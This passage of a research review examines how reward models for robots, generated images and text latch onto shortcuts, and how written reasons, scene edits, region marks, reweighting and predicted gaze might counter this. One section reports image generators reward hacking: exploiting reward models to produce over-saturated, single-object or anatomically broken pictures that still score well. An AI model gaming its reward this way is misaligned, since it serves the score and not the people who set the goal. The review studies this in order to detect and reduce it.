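| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 70.7% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
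| ReCouPLe, looser | 63.3% | 43.3% | 96.0% | 79.3% | 90.0% |

These are the largest gains in any image-based reward model considered here when a shortcut stops working. Forgetting can't explain accuracies of 70% to 96%, since a model that had learned nothing would score 50%. The strict version did better on the cubes, where every preference had the same reason, while the looser version did better on the backgrounds, where the reasons varied and the clips also differed in other ways that mattered.

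Most of the benefit came from the consistency loss, which restricts the rest of the reward. Without it, average accuracy on the swapped cubes in the two-task numerical version fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% achieved with preferences alone. This matches the planted-shortcut tests on clothing images, where HINT rewarded attribution on the garment but didn't stop the classifier from using the grey square.

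### How much the words contributed

ReCouPLe's results depend on training several tasks together. The larger cube was red in picking and pulling but blue in placing and pushing. The preferred background was blue in the plain pushing task and grey in the version with a wall. Colour therefore predicted the preference perfectly within each task, but no single colour did so in every task.

A model trained the ordinary way on the same tasks can still use colour, because each task has its own θ and the model can reward red in one task and blue in another. ReCouPLe makes this harder because clips from both tasks share the reason "the cube is larger", so the encoder needs a feature along ψ that is higher for the preferred clip in both. Size meets that requirement, unlike colour alone, although an encoder could still use colour if it also recognised the task from the scene.

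Hwang and colleagues didn't report results for ReCouPLe trained on a single task. With only one task, the method cannot distinguish size from redness. The vector for "larger", ψ, has no built-in connection to size in an image, so the encoder could place redness along ψ and achieve the same losses. The written reason helps only if the data include cases, perhaps from another task, where the shortcut behaves differently.

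It is also unclear how much the sentence's meaning mattered in the main cube tests, because every pair had the same reason. Another fixed sentence, such as "the table is brown", might have worked as well if its vector had a similar relationship to the task descriptions. The paper doesn't include a control trained with irrelevant or shuffled reasons, which would be the verbal equivalent of random marks. The background tests are more convincing on this point because they used four or five different reasons per task.

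A program wrote all the reasons. For the background tests, it calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the preferred clip, then picked one component at random as the reason, with stronger components more likely to be picked. If one component favoured the clip by 2 and another by 1, the program gave the first as the reason 73% of the time. Real raters might leave out the deciding factor or give a reason that didn't drive their choice.

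In the numerical cube tests, the strict version ranked 78.3% of the swapped picking pairs correctly when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, and 82.0% when all of them did. Using sixteen different phrasings raised accuracy to 86.7%, even though some mentioned the shortcut, such as "red cube is larger". Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 73.3% to 91.3%, while training on preferences alone improved only from 57.3% to 69.3%.

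Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often in the colour-swapped scenes than those trained on the baselines' rewards. This matters because Tien and colleagues found that accurate reward models can still produce bad policies. ReCouPLe's advantage when the shortcut failed also led to better behaviour, at least in simulation with the numerical inputs.

### What a sentence can single out

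A sentence can separate two properties of the same pixels, which a box can't do. For example, "the cube is larger" refers to the cube's size and not its colour. Words can also describe timing ("makes contact with puck sooner") or something that didn't happen ("avoids collisions"), neither of which can be boxed in the clip. They can carry over to other tasks too. On a new task with no preference data, the strict version of ReCouPLe ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 54.7% for preferences alone.

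A region's advantage is that it points directly at the input. A box around the arm and the object excludes the background, even if the background is blue in every preferred clip and there is only one task. A sentence about the pushing can't do that until the model has learned what the sentence refers to, which it has to learn from the same confounded clips. Combining a sentence with a box could make up for the weaknesses of each, but none of these studies tried it.

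### Moving the object instead

People can also break a correlation by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a robot arm that should stay away from a laptop. If someone drags the arm away from the laptop, they may also move it away from a nearby cup, so the correction doesn't show which object mattered. In their method, FERRET, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Here the person moves only the laptop, so its position must be what made the original motion unacceptable.

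The feedback is a sequence of states running from bad to good. Training uses a Bradley-Terry loss to make an estimated cost fall along the sequence. The relational model, one of several, scores each object's position relative to the robot's gripper, so moving an object left has the same effect as moving the gripper right.

To test this, the team trained the models with a cup beside the laptop, then moved the laptop. After training on robot corrections, every model gave a high cost to the area where the laptop and cup had been, and none learned that the laptop was the reason. After training on scene edits, the relational model came close to the true cost. Two graph-based models gave a high cost to too wide an area, and an earlier method, FERL, failed to connect the cost to the laptop at all.

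This experiment directly tests a confound in a learned reward feature, and changing the feedback fixed the problem for one of the models. However, the researchers created all the edits themselves, and the inputs were object types and positions rather than images. They plan a user study to find out when people would correct the scene and when they would correct the robot.

The same idea could apply to preferences over clips. Software could recolour the background of the preferred clip and ask the rater whether they still prefer it. This would supply the missing combinations of cues that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say are needed to identify causes, but a person or program would first have to flag the background as a possible problem.

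### Robots that ask about a feature

If people don't know what the robot has misunderstood, the robot could tell them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method in which the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. The method learns a linear reward over known features from demonstrations rather than preferences.

The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a person always keeps a coffee cup upright but passes a laptop at many different distances, the robot infers that the person may not have been paying attention to the laptop. It then says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the feature it asked about and less to the others.

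Twelve people tested the approach by guiding a real robot arm carrying a mug. Before giving demonstrations, they received no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour or heard which feature was uncertain. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. The table gives the average change in reward as a fraction of the range over all test trajectories.

| Before the demonstrations | Change in reward |
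|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Hearing which feature was uncertain | +0.021 |

Only the third group of results used the extra weight on the named feature. Without that weight, the change after hearing the feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question did affect what people did. They reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. But the study can't show that this change in behavior alone improved the reward.

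The study also had no planted shortcut, and the method's test for uncertainty could miss one. The test treats a feature that stays constant across demonstrations as one that the person controlled deliberately, so if the background were blue in every demonstration, the robot would have no reason to ask about it. Merker and colleagues use a language model to remove features irrelevant to the task, which might exclude the background, but only if it is already on the list of features.

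## Reward models for generated images and for text

People have marked far more images for text-to-image systems than for robots. Most of these marks show where a generated image went wrong, so that software can repair it or a generator can learn from more detailed feedback. The marks might also stop a reward model from basing its scores on the wrong cue, but the teams that collected them did not test this.

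### Clicking on the flaws

The best-known collection is RichHF-18K, built from about 18,000 generated pictures for *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023). Annotators clicked on anything implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and separately on anything that didn't match the prompt. Each click stood for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, or about 0.8% of the area of a square picture. The team chose clicks over boxes because clicking was much faster. Annotators then selected the words in the prompt that the picture didn't match, and scored the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

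The selected words identify errors that a click alone can't. If a requested dog is missing, there is nothing to click on, so the guidelines told annotators to select only the word. If a cat is the wrong colour, they selected the colour word and clicked on the cat. The colour word distinguishes an error in colour from one in shape, as the written reasons in ReCouPLe do.

Three people annotated each picture, and the team averaged their scores and their marks. The 27 annotators spent about 3,000 hours in total, or a little over three minutes per person per picture. All three gave the same score for about 25% of the pictures, and their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%. Liang and colleagues give no similar figure for the clicks. They noticed that annotators marked faces and hands more than necessary, perhaps because people naturally look at them. The team gave regular feedback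 to correct this and considers the remaining problem minor.

### A heatmap beside the score

The team trained one model to predict all of these annotations from a picture and its prompt:

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{scores}} + w_2 L_{\text{heatmaps}} + w_3 L_{\text{words}}$$

The first two terms are squared errors, and the third is the usual loss for predicting text. The model computes its scores and heatmaps from the same internal features, but in separate branches.

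This loss does not require the score to depend on the marked region. The model could place its heatmap exactly on a distorted hand and still base its score on the picture's colours, if colour predicted the scores in the training data.

The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the human annotations. The heatmap column covers only pictures where people had marked something implausible.

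| Model | Plausibility score | Prompt-match score | Overall score | Implausibility heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (separate networks for scores and heatmaps) | 0.495 | 0.108 | 0.337 | 0.506 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the scores | 0.390 | 0.398 | 0.353 | – |
| Joint model, one branch per annotation | 0.666 | 0.487 | 0.582 | 0.425 |
| Joint model, with the task named in the prompt | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.580 | 0.556 |

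The joint models predict scores much better, but they also differ from the other two in architecture and pretraining. The team would need to train the same model with w₂ = 0 to tell whether the marks helped, but they report no such run. A model can also predict scores well without producing good heatmaps. The model in the third row predicted plausibility scores much better than ResNet-50 but was worse at locating the flaws.

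Liang and colleagues used the predicted scores to improve Muse, a different kind of generator from those that made the pictures their scoring model was trained on. Muse drew eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the picture with the highest predicted plausibility for each prompt, if that score was high enough. Six people compared pictures for 100 new prompts. They preferred the fine-tuned version 52% of the time and the original 17% of the time, and saw no real difference in the rest. This is good evidence that the scores are useful on new kinds of pictures, but the heatmaps played no part in choosing the pictures used for fine-tuning.

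The team also turned the heatmaps into masks and had Muse redraw the flawed regions, but they show only examples of the results and no success rate. The same technique would be a good way to test whether the plausibility score depends on the flaw. One copy of a picture would have its marked region redrawn, and another would have an unmarked region of the same size redrawn. If the score depends on the flaw, repairing it should raise the score much more than the other change. The test would need a model trained without heatmaps for comparison, because the team also varied the colours of some training pictures and turned about a tenth of them grey, which alone could make a model rely less on colour.

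### Boxes from people, scores from a model

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialFlow-GRPO*, trained a reward model called SFReward for image editing, in which a system changes an existing picture according to an instruction. Expert annotators drew and labelled boxes around the edited regions in 14,276 examples, averaging 2.3 regions each. Google's Gemini-3-Pro then scored each region for how well the edit followed the instruction and how much it preserved, scored the background for staying unchanged, and wrote short reasons. People audited the results, but most of the judgements SFReward learned from were Gemini's, and people supplied only the locations.

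SFReward learned to produce the boxes, labels, scores and reasons. The team compared it with a version trained on the same source data with only whole-picture annotations. Adding the region annotations raised the overall score on one benchmark of editing judgements from 0.699 to 0.760, and on another from 0.583 to 0.615. This is the closest any of these image studies comes to testing a reward model with and without human marks. But the region annotations included extra scores and explanations from Gemini as well as boxes, so the gain may have little to do with location. Training a version with the same region scores but shuffled boxes would separate the effect of location from that of the extra annotations.

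The team then used SFReward to train an image editor. Flow-GRPO, the standard method they started from, generates several edits for one instruction and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, with the same adjustment applied across the whole picture. SpatialFlow-GRPO gives each region its own reward:

$$R_r = \frac{\sqrt{s_r\,q}}{C}$$

Here s_r is the lower of the region's two scores (or the background's single score), q is the quality of the whole picture and C is a constant. One example instruction is to make a man's shirt red and add a tree. The shirt scores 20, the tree 15 and the background 21, with a picture quality of 20. Without C, the rewards are 20 for the shirt, 17.3 for the tree and 20.5 for the background, whereas Flow-GRPO would give every part a reward of 19. Training then compares each region with the same region in the other attempts.

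The next table shows how much each version improved an editor called OmniGen2 on the GEdit benchmark, where it scored 6.42 before training.

| Reward used to train the editor | Gain |
|---|---|
| Whole picture only | +0.57 |
| Regions only | +0.50 |
| Equal mix of both | +0.62 |
| Equal mix, all regions weighted equally whatever their size | +0.70 |
| As above, with region rewards phased in gradually | +0.75 |
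| As above, with larger regions weighted somewhat more | +0.87 |

Region rewards alone did slightly worse than a single reward for the whole picture. Yang and colleagues suggest that region rewards amplify local noise and weaken the pressure to keep the whole picture coherent. Some differences in the table are small enough that chance variation between runs could explain them.

All these versions use the same reward model and change only how its scores reach the editor. SFReward receives the whole picture when it scores the tree, so the score could still depend on the lighting or the shirt. The background score offers some protection, because an editor that brightened the background to make the picture look better would lose reward there. But this requires an original picture for comparison, which a text-to-image system doesn't have. The team did not plant a shortcut or test for one.

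### What image generators exploit

Reward models for pictures do have weaknesses that a generator can learn to exploit. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator called Janus-Pro on four rewards:

- HPS, a model that learned from people's choices between pictures;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects;
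- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

HPS led to vivid, over-saturated pictures. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes built around one object. All four rewards also produced structural errors, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt, with obvious artefacts in only one of the two. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. ImageReward, the best existing reward model they tested, did so in 68%. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

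HPS's preference for strong colours looks like a shortcut, but its score barely responds to a third arm, which is a different problem. Penalising attribution outside a human-marked region can only make a model less sensitive to the rest of the picture, so it would not make the score respond to the arm. Training on clicks like those in RichHF-18K might, because they mark where the flaw is. Neither method deals with over-saturation, which, like the colour casts in the planted-shortcut tests, affects the marked region as much as the rest of the picture.

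For their own remedy, the team labelled about 200 whole pictures as clean or flawed, without marking regions. They then used software to search for the wording of a question about artefacts that a vision-language model answered most accurately. The new reward is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked if a picture has artefacts. This reward was higher for the clean picture in 80% of the pairs, though that figure would be too optimistic if any of those pictures were also used to choose the wording.

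Hong and colleagues added this artefact reward to each of the other rewards. The table shows scores for the larger version of Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with artefact reward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with artefact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
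| ORM | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. The artefact reward raised realism in every case but usually made the pictures somewhat less attractive, which the team attributes to less exaggerated colour. The smaller version of Janus-Pro became more realistic under all four rewards even without the artefact reward, so this kind of training doesn't always cause a net loss of realism. Adding the artefact reward raised its realism further.

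This comparison shows that about 200 whole-image labels can reduce a visible form of reward hacking. To justify collecting region marks, a team would need to show that they work better than these labels.

### Judging a picture from the words

Some reward models score a written answer to a question about a picture. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that these models often score the answer by its wording and make little use of the picture, much as question-answering models rely on the wording of the question.

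Reward models were trained on three sets of preferences, and each model was tested on all three. VLFeedback has preferences from GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. POVID pairs good answers with copies that contain deliberate errors, and RLHF-V pairs a model's answers with versions that people corrected. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
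|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID and slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of data was not the main cause of this drop, since cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 questions to 3,000 lowered accuracy on the other datasets by only half a point.

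When the team removed the pictures, the models did almost as well on familiar data using text alone. Models trained with pictures lost an average of only 2.8 points on their own datasets when tested without them, and models that never had pictures did 1.2 points worse than the full models.

In POVID, the inserted errors often add details that the question didn't ask for, so a model can learn to mark down such details without checking them against the picture. Length is another cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a length rule that works on one dataset fails on the other. Balancing the lengths lowered the accuracy of text-only models only slightly, so other cues in the wording remained.

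To measure the effect on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues sorted each test set by whether a text-only model ranked the pair correctly. The full model's accuracy was higher on the pairs the text-only model got right, by 39.5 points on average and by 14.2 to 57.5 points across test sets. Some of this gap may come from pairs that are hard for any model, such as mislabeled ones, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

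A mark on the picture may do nothing about this shortcut. Let t be the cue in the wording and v the evidence in the picture, with

$$r = w_t\,t + w_v\,v$$

If the wording already predicts the preferences, training can leave w_v close to zero. The score then barely depends on any pixel, so a gradient penalty outside the mark is already close to zero and does little to change the model. Sufficiency hides the unmarked part of the picture but not the wording, so the model can still rely on the wording.

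The uncertainty loss is more promising because it trains the model to have no preference when the marked region is hidden. But raters can also have good reasons that don't depend on the picture, such as preferring an answer that addresses the question, and this loss would penalise the model for using those too. Li and colleagues did not test any loss based on marks.

Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the full one and uses it to decide how much each pair counts:

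$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{full}} + L_{\text{text}}}$$

where the two losses are the ordinary Bradley-Terry losses of the two models on that pair. If the text-only model has a loss of 0.1 and the full model 0.3, the pair has a weight of 0.25. If the wording is misleading, and the losses are 1.5 and 0.5, the weight is 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the picture is needed. The text-only model is no longer necessary afterwards, and nobody has to mark anything.

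Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This tests reward models directly in a setting where a known shortcut stops working. The gain is larger than most of the mark-based methods achieved on classifiers.

Selecting answers with the better reward models also gave better results. For each question in three benchmarks, the team had a model write 64 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. On one benchmark, MM-Vet, the score was 43.4 without selection. Selecting with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, while selecting with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

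This method requires knowing that the shortcut is in the text, but not what it is. Li and colleagues suggest adapting it to other shortcuts, for example by replacing the text-only model with one that receives only the background. Hiding the regions that people marked could produce those backgrounds. The marks would then help to find the informative pairs without an attribution map. The data would still need to contain some pairs for which the shortcut fails. If every preferred clip has a blue background, the background model is never wrong, so no pairs get extra weight.

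### Predicted gaze over text

Researchers have also used gaze in reward models for text. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which uses software to predict how long a reader would look at each word of a response. The reward model receives these predictions as an extra input, and its loss stays the same.

With the best settings, adding predicted gaze raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 65.5% to 71.5% on one set of preferences, OASST1, and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another, HelpSteer2. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 58.5%. These gains are hard to credit to human attention, because the software predicts gaze from the same text that the reward model already has. It adds no information about why a particular rater preferred a particular response. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared the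 model with one that had no gaze input, but not with one given random or shuffled reading times.

*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier gaze method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. It can spread more to the right than to the left, because people reading English take in more text on that side. This raised accuracy over the earlier method from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1, from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback. But spreading the time equally in both directions reached 74.2% on OASST1, so most of the gain there seems to come from smoothing the reading times, whether or not the result resembles human reading.

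Neither team tested whether gaze reduces reliance on a shortcut. Response length is an obvious shortcut to test, since many text reward models favour longer responses. Longer responses also have higher total predicted reading times, so adding these times as an input could even make it easier for a model to rely on length. Testing the model on pairs where the shorter response is better would show whether it does.
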